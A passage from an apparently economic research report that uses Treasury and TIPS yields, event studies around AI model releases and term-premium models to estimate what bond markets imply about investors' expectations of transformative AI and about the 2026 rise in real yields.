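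Real rates fell more for the near future than for later years. The ten-year TIPS yield dropped by about 97 basis points over the same 75 days. Since the forward rate for years 5 to 10 fell by 63 basis points, the average rate for the first five years must have fallen by about 131. Andrews and Farboodi also find that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the faster releases. If investors were mainly revising their beliefs about an AI transformation in the 2040s, we would expect distant rates to move most.

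The larger fall at short horizons may also have pulled down the r* estimates, since the models use shorter yields as well as long ones.

### Long or short windows?

Andrews and Farboodi chose long windows because information leaks out early and because investors may need weeks to work out the complicated effects of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch sympathise with this argument but prefer a three-day window, because a longer one includes more unrelated news. They also argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to form a view quickly.

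Longer windows are much noisier. Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply that the ten-year TIPS yield typically moves by about 5.3 basis points a day. If daily changes are independent, it typically moves by about 9 basis points in three days, 30 in 31 days and 41 in 61 days. Averaging over 30 separate windows would reduce these figures to 1.7, 5.4 and 7.6. A true effect of 10 basis points would then be obvious in three-day windows if all of it occurred within them, but hard to distinguish from chance in 61-day windows.

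However, much of the effect may come before the release. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that yields start to fall 10 to 15 days beforehand. A three-day window would miss most of that decline, which may be why the ten-year TIPS yield falls by only about 4 basis points per release in Christensen and Rudebusch's data.

It is not clear how bond investors would know so much so early. A few outside testers have early access, and rumours spread, but Björkegren notes that a betting market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to move only four days before the release. The early fall could reflect leaks, or something else that tends to happen before AI companies release models. Andrews and Farboodi tested the second possibility by drawing their random dates from the dates of Fed meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases and Treasury auctions. The falls around faster releases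 remained significant for long-term bonds, so the timing of these events does not explain them.

Yields fell around major releases of closed models in each study, and the three-day results make it less likely that unrelated news in the longer windows explains the whole drop. But the studies use nearly the same dates and the same bond market, so they don't confirm the finding independently.

### Why might yields have fallen?

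Economists have suggested several explanations, which imply changes in different parts of a TIPS yield.

| Explanation | What would change in the yield |
|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Lower expected real short rates |
| Extinction or limitless plenty seems less likely | Lower expected real short rates from the time when it might happen |
| AI's gains go to wealthy savers, or workers save more because they fear for their jobs | Lower expected real short rates, and perhaps a lower real term premium |
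| AI holds down inflation, so the Fed can keep rates low | Lower expected real short rates, mainly in the next few years |
| Faster growth makes government debt safer | Less compensation for default, a lower real term premium and a higher convenience yield |

Andrews and Farboodi calculate how large the first two changes would have to be. Around releases, TIPS forward rates beyond ten years fell by 0.098 percentage points per release relative to their average change around all dates. With curvature of 2, this implies that investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points per release, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. If growth forecasts didn't change, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 0.098 points per release, or 2.93 points in total.

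The totals are too high because the windows overlap. Thirty windows contain about 1,800 daily changes, but the period has only about 850 trading days, so the sum counts many days more than once. The calculation also treats the whole fall as a change in expected rates, but in Christensen and Rudebusch's models, about half of the fall at shorter horizons comes from premiums.

Even with smaller numbers, both explanations are hard to believe. Under the first, investors would have had to become more pessimistic about growth just as forecasters expected faster progress in AI. Share prices don't clearly support this, since neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved much differently from usual over the full windows. Under the second, investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of extreme outcomes of at least 2.93%, because a probability can't fall below zero. That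 adds up to about 45% over twenty years, or about 25% if the yearly figure is halved to allow for the overlap. Some releases may have reassured investors that companies could control their models, but few bond investors can have started with fears that strong.

Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, but most at long maturities. If it had caused the fall in yields around releases, the forward curve should have tilted downwards. The curve fell by about the same amount at every horizon from 10 to 20 years, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little role. But this test covers only uncertainty about long-run growth. PIMCO suggests that people save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI. That could lower real rates within a few years, and would fit the larger fall at short horizons.

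If AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people, interest rates can fall even when growth rises, as in the models by Maresca and Caballero described earlier. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Maresca's paper. In the paper's baseline, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Yields fall only slightly at all maturities, even if people adopt AI very quickly. Event studies would then find small falls in yields even though investors expected an enormous transformation.

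This explanation also fits the difference between open and closed models better than the others do. The money from a closed model goes mainly to the company that owns it, while many firms can share the benefits of an open one. But the direct evidence is weak. Christensen and Rudebusch see no sign of the change in broader data such as saving rates.

They also mention Fed chairman Kevin Warsh's view that AI will hold down inflation. If AI expands what the economy can produce, the Fed could keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation. The rise in nominal bond prices relative to TIPS fits this view, but surveys of professional forecasters show no corresponding fall in expected inflation.

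The last explanation concerns the government's finances. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%.

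They put the resulting fall in nominal yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. They split the larger figure into 39 points of lower expected inflation, 44 of lower term premium and 17 of higher convenience yield. None of the fall comes from a lower expected real short rate, and their calculation assumes that real interest rates rise with productivity growth. If expected real short rates fell too, as Christensen and Rudebusch estimate with their models, safer government finances can't be the whole explanation.

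There is also some evidence against this explanation. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the price of insurance against a US default around releases, although few of these contracts trade. The explanation also doesn't predict that yields would rise after open releases, since growth from open models would raise tax revenue too. And Congress might respond to higher revenue by cutting taxes, as Lustig, Kung and Paron acknowledge it did in 2001 and 2003.

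If they are right, though, yields could fall this much without investors believing in transformative AI. In their sample of 17 releases, the ten-year nominal yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 over fifteen. By their estimates, investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 percentage points a year to produce the 9-basis-point fall.

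## How precisely do today's yields pin down the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s?

To estimate the real rates that investors expect in a particular decade, we apply the whole method to one day's yields, using the official real yields for 4 August 2026 from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

These are par yields. We convert them to zero-coupon yields by assuming that the forward rate stays constant between one maturity and the next. We calculated the last two columns of the table ourselves, using continuous compounding.

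| Maturity | Official par yield | Zero-coupon yield | Forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.14% | 2.13% | 2.1% for 2026 to 2031 |
| 10 years | 2.40% | 2.40% | 2.7% for 2031 to 2036 |
| 20 years | 2.75% | 2.80% | 3.2% for 2036 to 2046 |
| 30 years | 2.96% | 3.07% | 3.6% for 2046 to 2056 |

The split between the last two periods is uncertain because the Treasury has to interpolate the 20-year yield. The Federal Reserve publishes the average yield on all TIPS with more than ten years left, which was 2.94% that day. Those bonds mature fairly evenly between 2040 and 2056, so on the official curve their yields would average only about 2.8%. Either the curve is too low in the middle, or older bonds yield more because they are harder to trade.

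If the correct 20-year yield is 0.15 percentage points higher, the forward rate is 3.5% for 2036 to 2046 and 3.3% for 2046 to 2056, so it falls instead of rising. The forward rate for 2036 to 2056 as a whole is about 3.4% with either 20-year yield.

The ten-year real yield has risen by 0.55 points since August, to 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The change in the forward rate for 2036 to 2046 also depends on the 20-year yield. If the 20-year yield rose by 0.55 points too, so did the forward rate, but if it didn't move, the forward rate fell by 0.55 points. The monthly average of the 20-year yield rose from 2.76% in August to 2.92% in September (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), so at least some of the rise reached longer bonds.

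Changes of this size are common. Duffee estimates that a typical quarterly surprise in the ten-year nominal yield is 0.55 to 0.6 points. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November.

### What current models subtract

Models at two regional Federal Reserve banks provide corrections for the next ten years. The San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* (2026) uses a three-factor model, without surveys, to divide nominal yields into the average overnight rate investors expect and a term premium. On 19 November 2026, the ten-year yield was 5.04%, with an expected rate of 3.72% and a premium of 1.31 percentage points (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The two-year premium was only 0.24 points, so the premium for years three to ten averaged (10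 × 1.31 − 2 × 0.24)/8, or about 1.6 points.

Part of this premium compensates for inflation risk. Breakeven inflation and surveys in early 2026 implied an inflation risk premium of 0.2 to 0.4 points over ten years. Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, put it at about zero for the forward rate nine to ten years ahead. Subtracting zero to 0.4 points leaves a real premium of 1.2 to 1.6 points for years three to ten. The San Francisco Fed's premium is the yield minus the expected rate, so it already includes the convexity effect.

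The Cleveland Fed estimates real yields from nominal Treasuries, consumer prices, inflation swaps and surveys. Its model doesn't use TIPS, so it provides a separate check on them. Its ten-year real rate for August 2026 was 2.19%, according to FRED's *10-Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). The TIPS yield on 4 August was 0.21 points higher, a gap that could reflect taxes, the poor liquidity of TIPS or the deflation guarantee. The gap is consistent with the liquidity premium of 0.2 to 0.4 points estimated earlier. The Cleveland Fed's figure still includes the real term premium.

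We can use both corrections to estimate the average real short rate that investors expect from 2026 to 2036. Subtracting 0.21 points for liquidity and 0.9 to 1.3 points for the real term premium from the TIPS yield of 2.40% gives 0.9% to 1.3%. We calculated the real term premium by subtracting 0 to 0.4 points for inflation risk from the San Francisco Fed's ten-year premium. The two corrections come from different months, but the San Francisco Fed's premium changed by only 0.2 points over the year.

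Neither model offers a comparable correction beyond ten years. The San Francisco Fed's model uses no yields longer than that, and Kim and colleagues' published estimates also stop at ten years. The Cleveland Fed publishes expected inflation for up to 30 years, but its model uses Treasury yields only up to fifteen, according to Babypips' *Inflation Expectations Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland*. Its results for the 2050s therefore can't reflect the prices of 30-year bonds.

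### A range for each decade

We make four adjustments to turn forward rates into expected real short rates. All of them involve our own assumptions, especially after 2036.

- **Real term premium.** We subtract 0.3 to 1.7 points. The top of this range is the San Francisco Fed's estimate with a small convexity effect added back. The bottom is a full point below the low end of that estimate, because models without surveys tend to attribute too much to premiums. Models also disagree a lot about the level of expected rates. In 2019, estimates of the long-run real rate ranged from 0.5% to 2%, according to Kim and colleagues. For lack of anything better, we use the same premium for all three periods.
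- **Liquidity and safety.** The earlier estimates of bias were −0.2 to 0.4 points for a ten-year TIPS yield and 0.2 to 1.0 for a 30-year one. We assume that the bias grows steadily between those maturities, and work out what this means for forward rates.
- **Convexity.** We add back the effect for a random walk in which the real short rate typically changes by 0.3 to 0.7 points a year.
- **The 20-year yield.** We allow for the official figure being up to 0.15 points too low.

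| Period | Forward rate | Subtract: real term premium | Subtract: liquidity and safety | Add: convexity | Add: error in 20-year yield | Expected real short rate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 to 2036 | 2.7% | 0.3 to 1.7 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0.6% to 2.7% | How long changes in short rates last, which determines the premium |
| 2036 to 2046 | 3.2% | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.6% to 3.6% | No published premium for this horizon |
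| 2046 to 2056 | 3.6% | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 1.6 | −0.3 to 0 | 0.3% to 4.3% | No published premium, and unknown volatility of real rates |

Estimates of expected real interest rates from today's yields have errors of about 1 percentage point in either direction for the early 2030s, 1.5 points for 2036 to 2046, and 2 points for 2046 to 2056. With curvature of 1, a 2-point error in the real rate means a 2-point error in expected growth, which is as large as a normal economy's growth rate.

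The true rate is more likely to be near the middle of each range than at either end, because all the adjustments would have to be wrong in the same direction for it to lie at an end. But the ranges for the last two periods could be too narrow, since we took the term premium from a shorter horizon. If investors who need very long bonds accept a negative premium for 2046 to 2056, as British pension funds seem to have done in 2021, the expected rate could be above 4.3%.

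The top of the range rises with the horizon partly because the possible convexity effect grows quickly, so the rise doesn't mean that investors expect higher rates in the 2050s.

### How large a chance of transformative AI could stay hidden?

Suppose investors see a probability *p* that AI will raise the real short rate by *J* points. This raises their average forecast by *p* × *J*. If our estimate of that forecast could be wrong by *e* points, then as a first approximation the smallest probability we could detect is

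*p* = *e*/*J*

With an error of 1 point and a jump of 10 points, a 10% chance of transformative AI could go unseen.

Because of convexity, bond prices react less than the average forecast does. If the jump would come at the start of a period of *n* years, a bond that pays at the end of the period loses a share 1 − e^(−*Jn*) of its value in that outcome. Its average value falls by *p* times that share. For the forward rate to rise by *e*, the average value has to fall by 1 − e^(−*en*), so the smallest visible probability is

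*p* = (1 − e^(−*en*)) / (1 − e^(−*Jn*))

with *e* and *J* written as decimals.

The table gives both results for four sizes of jump in growth. We assume a curvature of 1, so each extra percentage point of growth adds one percentage point to the real rate. The smallest jump corresponds to mainstream forecasts. KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, cites estimates by the Dallas Fed and Goldman Sachs that AI will add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The largest jump corresponds to Chow and colleagues' benchmark, in which growth is 30% instead of 2%.

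| Jump in the real short rate | 2031 to 2036, error of 1 point | 2036 to 2046, error of 1.5 points | 2046 to 2056, error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | Invisible even if certain | Invisible even if certain | Invisible even if certain |
| 3 points | 33%, or 35% with convexity | 50%, or 54% with convexity | 67%, or 70% with convexity |
| 10 points | 10%, or 12% with convexity | 15%, or 22% with convexity | 20%, or 29% with convexity |
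| 28 points | 4%, or 6% with convexity | 5%, or 15% with convexity | 7%, or 19% with convexity |

Convexity makes the size of the jump matter much less for detection after 2036. Ignoring convexity makes a jump of 28 points look almost three times as easy to detect as one of 10 points. Even if the jump were infinite, making the bond worthless whenever AI arrived, a 14% probability of AI arriving could go undetected in the rate for 2036 to 2046, and an 18% probability in the rate for 2046 to 2056.

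The timing matters even more. If the jump would come in 2036, the AI outcome has little weight in the forward rate for 2046 to 2056. A jump of 10 points could stay hidden in that rate unless investors gave it a probability above 52%, and a jump of 28 points could stay hidden unless they gave it a probability above 80%. The best place to look for a transformation is therefore the period in which it might begin, because yields on longer bonds may not reveal it even if investors think it likely.

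These calculations overstate the precision of the estimates because they assume we know what the expected real short rate would be without AI, and economists disagree about that by a point or more. If it would be 1% from 2036 to 2046, the top of our range, 3.6%, leaves room for a 36% chance of a 10-point jump in 2036 or a 24% chance of a 28-point one, while the bottom, 0.6%, leaves no room for any chance of a jump. August's yields are therefore consistent with investors ignoring transformative AI or giving it a probability of one in three, but not with their being confident of it. If investors were sure of a 10-point jump by 2036, the forward rate for the following decade would be around 11%.

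Comparing yields over time avoids the need to know what the rate would be without AI, but only if premiums stay the same. The 30-year real yield averaged 1.60% in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). By 4 August 2026 it had risen by nearly 1.4 points. But Covitz and Engstrom estimate that the premium in the forward rate nine to ten years ahead has risen by about 2 points over the past few years. If premiums for later years rose by a similar amount, they could explain the whole increase in the 30-year yield.

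### Why did real yields rise in 2026?

The ten-year real yield fell to its 2026 low of 1.72% on 27 February, according to Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). By 3 December it had risen by more than 1.2 percentage points. Several explanations for the rise involve AI, but only some of them are based on measurements.

Yields at different maturities show which future years account for the rise. Between 27 February and 4 August, the five-year real yield rose from 1.11% to 2.14%, the ten-year yield rose by 0.68 points, and the 20-year yield rose from 2.19% to 2.75% (the February figures are from Convextrade's *5Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* and *20Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*). We calculate that the rate rose by about 1.0 point for the first five years, 0.3 for years 5 to 10, and 0.4 for years 10 to 20. About three-quarters of the rise in the ten-year yield therefore came from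 the years before 2031, a pattern that news about an AI transformation in the 2040s would not produce.

The rise was also mostly real. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in the ten-year nominal yield since 27 February appeared in TIPS yields too. The Cleveland Fed's ten-year real rate, which doesn't depend on TIPS, also rose, from 1.62% in March to 2.47% in October, so the main reason can't be that TIPS became harder to trade.

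The ten-year nominal yield rose by 0.87 percentage points in the year to 19 November. In the San Francisco Fed's model, the average expected overnight rate accounts for 0.66 points of this rise and the premium for 0.20. We calculate from the two-year and ten-year figures that the expected rate rose by 1.06 points for the first two years and by 0.56 points for the next eight.

In the model, most of the rise therefore comes from expected short rates, especially those for the near future. Its estimates depend on how long changes in short rates last. They aren't strictly comparable between dates, because the bank re-estimates the model every day without revising older figures. The estimates are for nominal rates, but the small change in breakeven inflation suggests that expected real rates rose too.

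These estimates don't necessarily contradict Covitz and Engstrom, who blame a higher real risk premium. Their article appeared in February, before most of the 2026 rise, and it concerns rates nine to ten years ahead.

Covitz and Engstrom measure the premium but only infer its two causes, and they don't estimate how much of it comes from each. The first is the risk of supply shocks, which raise inflation and weaken the economy at the same time. If the Federal Reserve responds by raising rates, bonds lose value during a recession. A statistical model of past shocks suggests that this risk rose sharply in 2020. The second is government debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to reach nearly 120% of GDP in about ten years.

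Most explanations for 2026 itself rest on analysts' judgement. The most common is inflation, and Lange reports that consumer prices rose by 4.1% in the year to October. But the ten-year nominal yield was only 2.13 percentage points above the TIPS yield on 3 December, so investors don't seem to expect inflation to stay that high. Inflation could still have raised real yields by making investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise its overnight rate.

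One episode in September fits this account. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the ten-year nominal yield rose by about 0.15 percentage points in a day after business surveys showed strong growth and sharply rising costs. Traders then saw a greater chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. This should mostly affect rates for the next few years, which is where most of the rise occurred.

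In Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields*, a portfolio manager also blames worries about inflation, and dismisses the term premium as a cause because it is only 0.37 points. But that figure is the gap between the ten-year yield and the level that expected inflation would normally imply, so it doesn't separate expected real rates from premiums. It is also nearly a point below the San Francisco Fed's estimate.

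Other analysts emphasise borrowing. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government's deficit was heading for about $1.9 trillion. UBS's *Navigating higher long-end yields* also cites deficits and technology companies' debt, along with inflation and the war with Iran. Neither source estimates how much this borrowing raised yields.

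AI companies' borrowing could raise yields in two ways. Investors may want a higher premium to hold the extra bonds, which would raise yields without changing the expected real short rate. Or the companies' spending on data centres may compete with other investment, so that the Federal Reserve has to keep real rates higher for some years. Neither case requires bond investors to believe that AI will transform growth.

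Strategists at the Dutch bank ING think inflation and deficits are the main reasons for the recent rise in long-term yields and that AI accounts for about a fifth of it, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attribute about 70% of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and only about 25% to AI companies' debt. The article describes no model or calculation behind these figures, so they are best treated as judgement. They are also hard to reconcile with event studies such as PIMCO's, in which long-term yields tended to fall around AI releases.

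Even if ING is right, AI's effect is small. The 30-year nominal yield rose from 4.63% on 27 February to 5.66% on 5 October, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). If ING's percentage breakdown applies to that rise, AI added about 0.2 percentage points, including 0.14 from expected productivity. With curvature of 1, the productivity part corresponds to 0.14 percentage points of extra growth a year, about half of what the Dallas Fed and Goldman Sachs forecast.
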